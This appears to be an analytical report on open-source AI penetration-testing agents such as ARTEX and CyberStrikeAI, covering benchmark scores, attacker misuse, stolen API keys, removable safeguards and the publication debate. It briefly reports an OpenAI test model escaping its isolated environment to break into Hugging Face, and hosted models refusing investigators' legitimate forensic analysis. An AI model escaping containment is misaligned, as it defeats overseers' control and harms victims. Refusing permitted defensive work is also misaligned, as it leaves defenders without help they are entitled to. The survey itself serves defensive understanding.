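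Five entries are mainly research code: hackingBuddyGPT, AutoPentester, VulnBot, MAPTA and the university version of PentestAgent. Researchers publish such code so that others can check or extend a paper, and they often stop maintaining it when the project ends. An outsider with enough patience can run it, but a criminal has little reason to choose it over Strix or PentAGI, which have documentation and regular users. CISA did not name any of the five in its examples, and neither did the Italian and Swiss agencies that issued warnings in late November. Someone may still have misused them, and an intruder could also borrow an idea from a paper without using its code.

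Whether a package is dormant is a poor guide to its risk. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI no longer have an official open-source version, but both remain among the packages that investigators mention most. CAI may also have become inactive. Strix, by contrast, was active and growing. Resecurity reported that it had about 38,800 stars in mid-2026, and the company's website later showed 62,700.

### Tools missing from the list

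Merket's selection can be tested against other lists. *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reported on Resecurity's analysis on 30 July, so that analysis came too early to take account of ARTEX's use by intruders. The two headline tools missing from Merket's list are T3MP3ST and XBOW.

Leaving out XBOW, a commercial service, makes sense if the aim was to list software that an intruder could download. That doesn't explain the absence of T3MP3ST, which is open source. T3MP3ST gives eight agents separate jobs, from reconnaissance to removing traces, and drives them with a coding agent that the user already has. It blocks connections to public machines outside the declared target, but Resecurity notes that an attacker could remove this restriction. T3MP3ST resembles ARTEX in design and purpose at least as closely as Nebula or Shannon does.

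SOCRadar covers 11 tools, counting ARTEX as a bonus entry, and eight of them are on Runtimewire's list. Of the other three, AgentFence belongs to a different category because it tests whether AI agents can be tricked. Reaper is mainly a workbench for human web testers, though it includes an experimental AI chat. The serious omission is Decepticon, an open-source system built to run a whole attack, including moving between machines inside a network. Resecurity also mentions it.

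These two rosters, like Merket's, survey products. Warnings based on intrusions are a stricter test, and the list covers the tools they name somewhat better. The Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies named ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness, according to The Hacker News, and four of the five are on the list. CISA's five examples are most likely on it too.

Merket's list omits DeepSeek Harness, which is published under the GitHub account of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. The name suggests general software for running models as agents, while almost everything on the list is presented as a security tool. If the list included a general harness, readers could ask why it left out Claude Code and Codex, which attackers can use in similar ways. Leaving out all such programs keeps the list short but misses some of what investigators have found in attacks.

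The other omission known from real attacks is Hephaestus, which an operator controls through Telegram. Cisco Talos says the automated attacks it has seen use free scanners along with outside services, such as those for getting past CAPTCHAs, managing leaked passwords and disguising where traffic comes from. This makes Hephaestus look more like a criminal's kit than a tester's product, and someone compiling names from well-known GitHub projects could easily miss it.

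Merket's list is far from complete. By a rough count that excludes commercial services, it omits nine names: PentesterFlow, Pentest-MCP, NyxStrike and Excalibur, all from Resecurity's shorter entries, plus T3MP3ST, Decepticon, Reaper, DeepSeek Harness and Hephaestus. Merket's 18 would then be two-thirds of a total of 27.

The real total is almost certainly higher. People who compile these lists tend to notice the same popular projects, so the lists overlap, which makes each look more complete than it is. None of the lists can include private systems such as Recon, a home-made system that Google found.

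Merket's method favoured public projects with a name and a description, so the list includes university prototypes but not Hephaestus. Counting entries would therefore overstate the role of academic software in real attacks and understate that of general agents and home-made kits. The number of packages that intruders use could also be lower than 18, because several entries have no documented misuse.

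## What published tests show the packages can do

Researchers have tested only some of the 18 packages, nearly always on practice targets. The best results come from MAPTA and a 2026 version of PentestGPT. Their makers report that the two packages solve between 77% and 91% of a popular set of web hacking tasks, typically for about 20 cents a task. General-purpose coding agents score nearly as high with the same models and can score higher with a newer one.

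### What the tests measure

Most of the tests work like capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a target to find a hidden string of text, the flag. A package passes a task only if it returns the right flag. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) favoured the XBOW benchmark, which works this way, because a package scores nothing for merely warning of a possible flaw. The benchmark consists of 104 small web applications that together contain 26 kinds of flaw. The company XBOW, which also sells a testing service, commissioned penetration testing firms to write them.

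These applications are easier targets than a company's own systems. Each one has a deliberately planted flaw, whereas a real system may have no usable flaw, as *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) adds that XBOW has no active defences and no network of several machines to move through. An agent doesn't need to avoid detection because no defender is watching.

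*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the benchmarks in this field into five types: flag puzzles such as XBOW, complete single machines, networks of several machines, collections of publicly known flaws, and tests of one stage of an attack. The benchmark that came with hackingBuddyGPT is of the last type, with 13 Linux set-ups for testing privilege escalation. The closest thing to an office network is GOAD (Game of Active Directory), which has five Windows machines. A good score on web puzzles doesn't show that a package could get from one of those machines to the next.

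The puzzles may also have been in a model's training data. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested on an older set of contest puzzles, made up the target's replies in 38.4% of runs and sometimes produced the answer from memory. XBOW kept its tasks private until it released them, and they include a request that developers not train on them. Dhakal and colleagues also planted a new random flag before each run, so an old flag was useless, but a model could still have memorized how a task worked.

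### Early results

The original paper, *PentestGPT* (2023), presented the package as an imitation of a human tester. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the package's makers tried it on ten machines from Hack The Box, a website where people practise breaking into computers. It completed four, which put it among the top 1% of the site's more than 670,000 members, and the OpenAI fees came to $131.50.

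A person typed in every command during those attempts. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) notes that in one public demonstration the tool's author also did some steps independently, which leaves it unclear how much of PentestGPT's success came from the software. The results on the four machines are best credited to a skilled person and a 2023 model together.

hackingBuddyGPT removed the person in the same year. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) describes a prototype that tried to gain full control of Linux machines by itself. *PentestAgent* (2024) and *VulnBot* (2025) then divided the work among several agents. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, put VulnBot's best result at 69% task completion and noted that it struggled with anything other than text.

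Alias Robotics tested CAI on real targets in 2025 using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it chose after comparing several models. The company had people use CAI in bug bounty programmes, in which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws. In one week, users who were not security professionals reported six flaws, and professional bug hunters reported four others. The test was closer to real work than a puzzle is, but the number of reports is hard to turn into a success rate because it depends heavily on which programmes people choose and how long they spend on them.

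### Retests with newer models

All of these early figures understate what the same packages can do now. Deng and colleagues, several of whom made PentestGPT, ran the original PentestGPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot on the full XBOW set with several models, starting with GPT-4o, the generation that most such packages were designed for. PentestGPT solved 27% of the tasks with GPT-4o, 42% with GPT-5 and 53% with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode. With the same three models, PentestAgent solved 34%, 49% and 61%, and VulnBot solved 39%, 45% and 56%. The real improvement may be slightly larger, because the GPT-5.2 figures are averages of three trials and the earlier ones are the best of three.

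The same paper introduced PentestGPT V2, a design that estimates how hard each line of attack will be and drops the ones that look hopeless. Its makers report 85% on XBOW with GPT-5.2 and 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. In the paper's introduction, 91% is the peak and the mean is 89%, but in the results table 91% is the mean. Either way, V2 scores far higher than the original, so a score quoted for "PentestGPT" is ambiguous without the version.

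Peng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, giving 13 packages the same model, DeepSeek v3.2, and two attempts at each of 22 XBOW tasks. Easy tasks were worth two points, medium tasks three and hard tasks five, so a perfect score over both attempts was 130. CyberStrikeAI scored 55, VulnBot 27 and PentestGPT 18, and none of the three solved a hard task in the main comparison. CTFSOLVER, which is not on Merket's list, had the top score of 88.

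Some of the names in Peng and colleagues' tables are also confusing. They shorten CyberStrikeAI to "CyberStrike", and their "newmapta" is a separate project from MAPTA. They tested a version of PentestGPT that a project called GH05TCREW had modified to work without a person. One of the two PentestAgent projects used to be called GHOSTCREW, which is presumably the same group, so the 18 points may reflect that package's abilities as much as PentestGPT's.

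The table sets the main results beside those of the general coding agent Codex. A dash means there is no comparable cost figure.

| Package | Tasks | Model | Result | Cost per task | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, original | 104 XBOW | GPT-5.2 | 53% | – | Deng and colleagues |
| PentestAgent | 104 XBOW | GPT-5.2 | 61% | – | Deng and colleagues |
| VulnBot | 104 XBOW | GPT-5.2 | 56% | – | Deng and colleagues |
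| PentestGPT V2 | 104 XBOW | GPT-5.2 | 85% | $0.18 (median) | Its makers |
| MAPTA | 104 XBOW | GPT-5 | 77% | $0.21 | Its makers |
| CyberStrikeAI | 22 XBOW | DeepSeek v3.2 | 55 of 130 points | – | Peng and colleagues |
| Codex | 104 XBOW | GPT-5 | 67% | $0.27 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Codex | 104 XBOW | GPT-5.2 | 80% | $0.49 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Codex | 104 XBOW | GPT-5.5 | 92% | $0.67 | Dhakal and colleagues |

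The agents in the table worked without human help, except possibly the original PentestGPT, which Deng and colleagues still classify as a copilot for a human tester.

None of the three comparisons includes ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike AI, Strix or Shannon. Of the five frameworks that CISA gave as examples from real intrusions, only CyberStrikeAI has a score. The tests therefore provide little information about the packages that matter most to defenders. The makers of other tools publish high scores. For example, SOCRadar reports that the maintainers of Decepticon, which is not on the list, claim 102 out of 104 on XBOW.

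### Why two headline scores may not be comparable

In one XBOW task, the developer of an application left a password in its code. If Shannon and CyberStrikeAI both attempted the task, Shannon's free edition would find the password almost at once because it has the source code. Under the rules that Peng and colleagues used, CyberStrikeAI would have access only to the running website and would first have to find where the site exposes the password. If both returned the flag, each would score one success, even though CyberStrikeAI's task was harder.

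Over 104 tasks, that advantage could give Shannon a much higher total without making it any better at attacking an unfamiliar website.

Scores can also differ with how testers count solved tasks. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two runs. It solved 59 tasks both times and 81 at least once. A maker who counted every task solved in either run could report 78%, while one who averaged the runs would report 67%.

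Results also depend on who runs the test. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) report in *APT-Agent* that their own package succeeded 84.29% of the time and PentestGPT 18.57% "under matched conditions". They had more reason to tune APT-Agent than PentestGPT. Deng and colleagues, whose V2 beat every older package they tried, also had more reason to tune their own.

Some comparisons change both the package and the model. Jaswal and Baghel's *AWE* (2026) compares the authors' own package, which solved 54 XBOW tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, with MAPTA, which has a published result of 80 with GPT-5. The model probably explains only a little of that 25-percentage-point gap. When Deng and colleagues ran five other packages on both models, GPT-5 scored three or four points higher with four of them and one point lower with the fifth. AWE might benefit unusually from GPT-5, but only a run with that model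 would show it.

### Is it the package or the model?

Dhakal and colleagues tested how much a specialised package adds. They gave Codex only a web address and ordinary tools, without a security planner, special memory or a team of agents. With GPT-5, Codex averaged 67.3% on XBOW, against 76.9% for MAPTA. With GPT-5.2, it averaged 79.8%, against 85.0% for PentestGPT V2. On these figures, a specialised package adds between five and ten percentage points.

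The ten-task gap between Codex and MAPTA may be partly luck. Pi, another coding agent in the study, solved 58 tasks on one run and 46 on the next with nothing changed. Dhakal and colleagues also took the two packages' scores from the makers' papers without rerunning the packages, and they had to repair about 40 of the tasks before using them.

A newer model made a bigger difference. Codex's score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5, slightly above the best score PentestGPT V2's makers had reported with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also raised the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 a task, but this explains little of the rise, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less. OpenAI has released stronger models since that study came out in July. So few tasks remain unsolved that XBOW scores can no longer separate the best systems.

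In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, packages running the same model scored anywhere from 18 to 88. Two plain coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, scored 69 and 72 with short prompts and a few tools. Only four of the 13 packages beat both. The best package scored 16 points above the better plain agent, and the worst scored 54 points below it. A package can therefore change the result, but most made the model perform worse than it would have in an ordinary coding agent.

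This can happen with VulnBot because its three phases run in a fixed order. If it misses a page in the first phase, the later phases lack the information they need. A plain agent can go back and look again at any time.

Extra features didn't reliably help either. CyberStrikeAI scored 58 with 115 tools and 55 with 30. On one task it had a tool made for that kind of flaw and never used it. Its score rose to 61 when the researchers removed its library of security knowledge. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are a reason to be sceptical of products that advertise thousands of skills. Dhakal and colleagues similarly found that Codex solved fewer tasks on average after they added detailed security instructions.

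Deng and colleagues attribute the older packages' weak results to the packages' age. The designers of these packages built in summaries because models could take in little text, and divided work among agents because models followed long instructions badly. Newer models need less of this help. As evidence, Deng and colleagues say the differences between five packages shrank by about half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That is true in relative terms, but the gap between best and worst fell only from 12 percentage points to 9, and rose again to 11 with GPT-5.2. The explanation is plausible, but these numbers support it less strongly than Deng and colleagues suggest.

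Results also depend on how well the model suits the package. Peng and colleagues swapped the models in two packages that are not on Merket's list. One of them, XBow-Competition, scored 99 with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 55 with GPT-5.2. The package ends a run whenever the model replies without calling a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes did so after about 20 of its 100 permitted rounds. GPT-5.2 solved about 80% of the full XBOW set in Codex. Its general reputation was a poor guide to its score in XBow-Competition, and a small change to the package's stopping rule might have raised that score considerably.

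Eight of the 13 packages in that comparison reported a false flag at least once, and switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. Benchmark testers can catch these errors because they have the correct answers, but an intruder has nothing to check against. This is consistent with the case on the exposed ARTEX servers, where agents mistook an ordinary web reply for stolen cryptocurrency.

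A good package may save money even where it adds little ability. MAPTA cost about 21 cents a task with GPT-5, compared with 27 cents for Codex. Failures account for most of the expense. With GPT-5.5, Codex spent an average of 43 cents on a task it solved and $3.47 on one it didn't. Real targets often have no flaw to find, so the average attack will probably cost closer to $3.47. An agent that stops when it is unlikely to succeed would then be worth more than the benchmark suggests.

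The evidence that specialised design matters is strongest for networks of several machines. Deng and colleagues studied 200 failed runs and found that better tools would fix most failures on short web tasks. On GOAD, a network of five machines, 79% of failures persisted even with better tools, because agents forgot passwords they had found earlier or stuck with a hopeless approach. PentestGPT V2 took over four of the five machines, while none of the older packages took over more than two.

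Neither Dhakal and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested a plain coding agent on such a network, so its makers' result has no baseline, and a newer model might close that gap as well. Deng and colleagues wrote in February that current models could not find truly new ways into a system. That judgement already looks dated, because agents directed by Cairn found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in the November attacks on universities.

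## What "openly available" means, and whether such tools should be published

An attacker using one of these packages needs the code, a language model good enough to drive it, and computers to run it all. People who call a package "openly available" usually mean only that anyone can download the code, which is the easiest part to get. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Ian Gray of the threat intelligence company Flashpoint points out that the frameworks are free. "What criminals are still figuring out is how to run them," he adds. On Russian-language forums, Flashpoint has seen people ask for tutors, offer to work unpaid to learn, and look for uncensored AI models to power the tools.

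Code is also the hardest part to take back. An AI company can close a customer's account and a cloud provider can switch off a rented machine, but nobody can delete a program from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. The owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew their software in autumn 2026, but copies of both stayed in circulation.

### The withdrawal of ARTEX

Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News, citing the internet-scanning company Censys. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August, but the FBI also says July. The same account publishes an asset-scanning platform with more than 2,000 stars, so ARTEX came from someone who already made tools for security testers. ARTEX collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks, nearly the whole time it was public.

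On 8 October, the developer, Autumn-27, posted a statement in Chinese denying any connection to the attacks. Autumn-27 wrote that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, that unlawful use went against the developer's intent, and that the project would get no more updates and would become closed source. The code disappeared from public view within about a day.

That last line is ambiguous. "No more updates" suggests that Autumn-27 stopped working on ARTEX, while "closed source" suggests that the developer kept it for private use. YAC News notes that GitHub shows the same "not found" page for a deleted project and a private one, so outsiders can't tell which happened. The paid edition, ARTEX PRO, doesn't settle it either, because the FBI and Google both mention it without naming the seller, and anyone with a copy of the code could have produced it.

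Other people kept the free version going. One copy on GitHub comes with a promise of continuous maintenance, and another is an English translation. The software security company ReversingLabs examined 184 ready-to-run samples and sorted them into 11 families built on the same core. Some people had renamed their versions AntiFox or ScopeWeaver, and some had given the control page a harmless-sounding title. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reported on 12 November that attackers were using AntiFox to hunt for credentials and get into organisations' cloud accounts. A day later the FBI wrote that the surviving copies and the commercial version were "ensuring continued availability to threat actors".

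### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook owned CyberStrikeAI by the time the tool disappeared. ThreatBook's *News Releases* date the purchase to 30 September. Two days later, Veloso (2026), in *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*, reported that ThreatBook would keep the open-source version, adding controls to reduce misuse, and introduce an enterprise edition. ThreatBook claimed at the time that CyberStrikeAI had more than 6,600 stars and was running in more than 2,300 networks.

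The open-source version lasted another eight weeks. On 16 October ThreatBook launched RedAgents, a product that combines AI penetration testing tools, and on 26 November it discontinued the free CyberStrikeAI with immediate effect. ThreatBook explained that attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, to strike "at speeds and scale that were recently unimaginable". It removed the software and related projects from GitHub and similar sites, and told users to be wary of forks and "question their safety and reliability". It now offers a closed edition within RedAgents to "verified enterprises only".

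ThreatBook had both a commercial and a safety reason for withdrawing CyberStrikeAI. Anyone who wants an official version now has to become a ThreatBook customer, but the safety reason is still credible, given the attacks on schools and universities that Kaspersky had reported that month. According to The Hacker News, the project's page had included the instruction "Use CyberStrikeAI only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test", which did little to prevent misuse. Independent forks were still online after the withdrawal.

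### What stars and forks count

The usual figures for CyberStrikeAI's popularity, more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, come from an archived copy of its page dated 10 October. ThreatBook removed the project more than six weeks later, so the final totals were probably higher.

Neither number shows how many people use a tool. GitHub users can star or fork a project with one click and never run it, while others download the code without doing either. ThreatBook's figure of 2,300 networks would be more useful if the company had explained how it counted them and how many of the owners had agreed to a test.

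Each fork is a full copy outside the original owner's control. Both packages' licences give users an irrevocable right to copy and republish the code as long as they follow the terms, even if the owners stop distributing it themselves.

### Where attackers get a model

A fork of ARTEX is useless until its operator connects a model to it. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' servers that analysts have examined, and the FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their balance of ability and low cost, and to a lack of visible guardrails when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

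DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so an attacker could download one and run it in private. The FBI doesn't say how many attackers did this. An operator who wants to keep costs down may well prefer to rent the model over the internet and pay only for what the agents use. The host could then still cut off access, but because the weights are open, other companies can host the same model, and an operator who loses one account can look for another.

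The model also doesn't need to be the best available. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the US contractor had the models try to break into a live network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness, or software that directs a model's work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the design of a package matters most on networks. If this holds generally, publishing a good framework makes weaker models, including free ones, more dangerous.

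Some attackers steal their access to AI models. Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy machines that imitate real services and record what intruders do. Amazon's CJ Moses reported that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot captured requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory from attack campaigns. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* names two of the targets, which are programs that organisations use to build or run applications on top of AI models. These programs hold API keys, secret codes that identify a customer to a model provider. Baba Aissa (2026) explains in *Pirater pour survivre* that the attackers then used stolen keys to power their own agents.

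Most likely, the decoys could read the agents' memory because some attackers had connected ARTEX to a decoy, thinking it was someone's unprotected AI service. ARTEX would then have sent its recorded findings to the decoy with each request. This is unusually direct evidence of what the attackers were trying to do, but because it comes from decoys, it can't show how many real keys they stole or how much of their activity ran on stolen accounts.

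Intruders were stealing AI services before ARTEX existed. On 28 November 2025, the cloud security company Sysdig watched one break into an Amazon cloud account using credentials from a publicly readable storage folder. The intruder gained administrator rights in under ten minutes, then ran AI models at the victim's expense. ARTEX lets an attacker automate the search for such accounts, and its agents can use each key they find to keep searching until the key's owner notices the bill and cancels the key.

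A stolen key also hides the attacker behind a legitimate customer, so a provider that closes the account may cut off the victim while the attacker moves on to another key. But a stolen key doesn't remove the model's own safeguards. A hosted model that refuses to help with an intrusion will normally refuse no matter who is paying, which may be why forum users still ask for uncensored models.

### Computing power

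Computing power is a small obstacle if the model runs elsewhere, because the framework can run on an ordinary rented server. Bureau of AI's *Hackers abused AntiFox AI pentesting tool to steal credentials* reports a finding by the security company Arctic Wolf that attackers ran their copies of AntiFox on Alibaba's cloud. An operator who also wants to keep the model private needs graphics cards, and the most capable open-weight models need many. The group UNC6508 avoided that expense by hijacking cloud machines.

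Attacking a single target can cost very little. The security company WatchGuard describes researchers who set an AI model to look for flaws in WordPress, the website software. After about ten hours and $25 of computing, the model had combined several weaknesses into a working attack that needed no password. Costs add up for someone who attacks hundreds of organisations at once, so stolen keys help most with attacks on that scale.

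### Cheap testing for defenders

People who favour publishing these packages argue that defenders need to test their systems more often than they can afford to. Help Net Security's *BugBase Pentest Copilot Enterprise automates black-box pentesting*, a report on a product launch, describes manual tests from the outside as costly, occasional and sometimes months long. BugBase has a reason to stress this because it sells an alternative, but the problem is real. An organisation that changes its website every week and pays for one test a year spends most of the year running code that no tester has seen.

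Xue Feng, ThreatBook's chief executive, made the same case when the company bought CyberStrikeAI: "Such capabilities should not be confined solely to cybercriminals, APT groups and saboteurs." (APT groups are skilled, persistent intruders, often working for governments.) Feng wanted defenders to have the tools so that they could think and act like attackers. Eight weeks later, ThreatBook withdrew the free version, though it still offers the capability to users it has verified.

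Many defenders are slow to repair flaws after finding them. They may have to test a patch on a spare system, find a time to interrupt the service, or wait for a supplier. WatchGuard reports that demonstrations of the WordPress attack appeared within hours of the flaws becoming public. It tells organisations to think in hours rather than days about serious flaws in internet-facing systems. Governments struggle with this too. Otto reports that after Canada's government discovered agentic activity of its own, it warned that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it applied patches.

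If an attacker and a defender run the same free package against the same website on the same day, both may find the same flaw, and the attacker can use it immediately. But the defender can test before the site goes live, and can give the agent source code and staff accounts that an outsider lacks. Organisations that test early and repair quickly probably gain from free packages, while those that do neither get no benefit and face better-equipped attackers.

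The need for affordable testing also doesn't quite show that anyone should be able to download the code anonymously, because a hosted service could offer cheap tests to customers who prove that they own the target. The argument for publication therefore also depends on the claim that such services would leave out too many defenders, which is plausible. Schools, charities and independent researchers may fail a check designed for large companies, and vendors don't sell everywhere. ThreatBook's enterprise edition, for example, began as a trial in mainland China, with the rest of the Asia-Pacific region due to follow.

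### Would attackers build the tools anyway?

Withholding a framework mainly deprives defenders if attackers can write their own, and there is a good deal of evidence that capable attackers can. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product, throughout campaigns lasting weeks. Those campaigns took place months before ARTEX came out. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on logs of conversations that hackers left behind on computers. Some of the hackers used AI as a "malicious software engineer", and a few of the programs it wrote were very sophisticated.

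Trend Micro, another security company, followed two groups, one Spanish-speaking and one Portuguese-speaking, that had apparently developed similar methods independently. Their agents wrote hacking tools and scripts during attacks instead of relying on ready-made ones. The groups also used some open-source tools, so even attackers who can generate code on demand save effort by using what others have published.

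Some attackers may still need a ready-made package. The China-linked espionage group that tried to design a testing framework with Gemini never succeeded, although Google's intervention may have stopped it. People asking for tutors on Russian-language forums are even less likely to write their own.

Publication also gives attackers these tools sooner. The FBI has evidence that intruders were using ARTEX in August, within about five weeks of its release. Hardly any organisation could have studied the package and adjusted its defences in that time. On 23 November, *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), by two researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, described "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" within a few weeks. The published packages probably contributed, but AI models were improving over the same period, and investigators who had just learned to recognise agentic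 attacks would have found more of them.

CISA takes a position between the two camps. It says that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the flaws they exploit, but let them work faster and against more targets. If that is right, a published package gives a skilled group little that it couldn't have built itself, though it may still do a lot of damage by saving every attacker time. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned that if autonomous attacks become available cheaply, "we may have to prepare for an avalanche of new cyberattacks".

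The argument that attackers will build tools anyway is therefore strongest for simple frameworks, which a coding agent could reproduce in an afternoon, and for packages that already have close equivalents. It is much weaker for a package that is easier to run or clearly better than anything else. Booz Allen's cheap harness complicates both sides' arguments, because it suggests that a framework can make a large difference but may not be hard to write.

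### Studying open code

Security researchers often defend publication by arguing that defenders can examine open code, learn what traces it leaves and write rules to detect it. Open code also helps academics. Peng and colleagues, for example, could test CyberStrikeAI without its knowledge library because they had the code.

However, defenders can learn a lot without the source code. ReversingLabs grouped the ARTEX forks by analysing compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. Investigators also recover such programs from attackers' servers, so a tool that circulates only among criminals doesn't stay secret for ever. Openness gives defenders an earlier and clearer view, but whether this outweighs the harm depends on whether they examine the package before attackers start using it. With ARTEX, the main public analyses came in October and November, after at least two months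 of misuse.

Attackers can study and change the code too. Renaming a fork defeats a search for the original name, and an agent that writes a new script for each victim, like those Trend Micro followed, gives defenders less to match. Safeguards in open code are just as easy to remove, so anyone who could edit CyberStrikeAI could delete its default block on government domains. The additional controls that ThreatBook promised in October would have had the same weakness. ThreatBook may have dropped the plan for this reason, though it hasn't said so.

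### When hosted models refuse defenders

Defenders also complain that AI companies' safeguards get in their way more than in attackers'. WatchGuard gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. After an AI agent broke into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to go through about 17,000 recorded events. Its investigators wanted leading hosted models to analyse the intruder's commands and techniques, but the models' safety restrictions blocked some of that work. The investigators turned to an open-weight model on machines they controlled. (OpenAI later identified the intruder as a model from one of its own internal tests, which had got out of its isolated environment.)

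WatchGuard calls this an "uncomfortable asymmetry", because attackers can choose open-weight models or ones whose safeguards they have broken. The FBI's remarks about DeepSeek support that point. However, WatchGuard's account of the Hugging Face case is second-hand, from an episode of its own podcast. A safeguard that checks only the text will have trouble distinguishing an investigator who pastes in an attack from an attacker who wants to carry it out.

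The case is a good argument for letting defenders use capable models without these refusals. It is a weaker argument for publishing attack frameworks, since Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would read the evidence and had no use for an attack package. AI companies could help by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the restrictions for them. WatchGuard doesn't think removing all safeguards is realistic, and it advises organisations to find out before an emergency what their AI tools will refuse.

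### What withdrawal still achieves

Withdrawing a package doesn't take it away from people who already have it. After the FBI's alert in November, the incident response firm Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be hosting ARTEX. Arete also noted that attackers could still get the code from archives and forks.

Losing the official version does make things harder for newcomers. Somebody who reads about ARTEX in the news can no longer download the current version from the author's page or ask the developer for help. They have to choose among copies by strangers, at least one of which contained a backdoor. This may deter some inexperienced criminals, but it is also a problem for legitimate testers, who are more likely than criminals to obey a notice telling them to stop.

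A withdrawn package may become obsolete as its old procedures stop working, but this may happen more slowly for ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI than for most software because their operators can plug in a newer model. PentestGPT's original design nearly doubled its XBOW score with a newer model. A copy of ARTEX from September could improve in the same way without any change to its code, and some of the forks also have maintainers.

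Withdrawal would probably achieve more in the first few days, before many people had made copies. Both owners acted after attackers had adopted the software. An owner who is unsure can publish later but cannot reverse a release, which is a reason for caution even if the benefits and harms look about equal.

### Staged and vetted access

In a staged release, the maker gives a package to a few testers, watches how they use it and lets in more people over time. With vetted access, the maker checks who customers are before they can use it. Under either approach, defenders could have examined ARTEX while few intruders had it, and Autumn-27 could have stopped distributing it while there were still few copies. The benefit would have been partial, because intruders would have had to use something else in August and several of them could have turned to PentAGI or an ordinary coding agent.

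ThreatBook's new arrangement is a form of vetted access. According to Veloso, the company planned permission controls for each action an agent takes and a full audit trail, and promised that the software and its data would stay entirely inside the customer's network. Customers value that privacy because a record of their weaknesses would be very useful to an intruder. But ThreatBook may therefore never see how a customer uses the software, so the initial check matters a lot. A customer's employee could misuse the package or leak it.

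The maker of a hosted service keeps more control because it never hands over the code, can require proof that the customer owns each target, and can close an account. But the customer must trust the maker with the results. The maker's servers would also attract attackers, because those servers would hold a list of flaws at many organisations.

Criminals can offer hosted services too. Gray expects pay-per-use services that supply the framework, the model and the computers together, as ransomware sellers already do. Such a seller could start from a copy of ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, and its customers would not need to understand any of the parts. Vetting by legitimate makers would not stop that business, but the seller would still need models and computers. AI companies and cloud providers can cut off access to those, while nobody can cut off access to the code.

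## How widespread the packages are

By 5 December 2026, security companies or public agencies had reported attackers using five of the 18 packages: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI. The evidence for ARTEX and Cairn is detailed, but the evidence for HexStrike AI is little more than a mention in a government alert. Internet scans have found thousands of servers running ARTEX, and nobody knows how many belong to attackers.

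"Widespread" may refer to the number of packages published, copies made by others, servers exposed to the internet, or intrusions in which an investigator identified a package. A tool that is common by one measure may be rare by another. For example, Strix received far more GitHub stars than ARTEX, but no public report appears to identify Strix in an intrusion.

### Packages and copies

Published counts of the packages run from 18 to about 30. Le Fil IA's *Artex et les autres* (2026), an automated French summary of an article by ZDNET France, cites a French specialist who knew of at least 20 such frameworks on GitHub. The French security company GitGuardian found nearly 30 and sorted them into five families, from research prototypes to systems for attacking whole networks. Le Fil IA publishes its summaries without human review, so the figures may be wrong, but both counts are close to the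 27 names on Merket's list and the rival lists combined.

Copies are harder to count, since forks and downloads reflect interest more than use. One example is the backdoored copy of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a site where programmers share ready-to-run software. According to YAC News, which cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the copy had about 9,000 downloads, but only 62 reachable ARTEX servers were running it between 2 and 4 November. Many of the downloads were probably automatic or repeated, some people must have tried the software and deleted it, and other copies may have been running where scanners couldn't detect them.

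### Servers that anyone can find

Companies such as Censys scan the internet and record what responds. Operators control many of the packages through a web page, so researchers can search these records for that page and count the results. In mid-November, Cisco Talos reported more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI, based on a search for pages with "PentAGI" in the title.

Censys also counted ARTEX hosts (machines with their own internet address). *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports 1,465 on 5 November. A Ukrainian news report on the same research, *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026), adds that more than 800 separate deployments let visitors in without a password.

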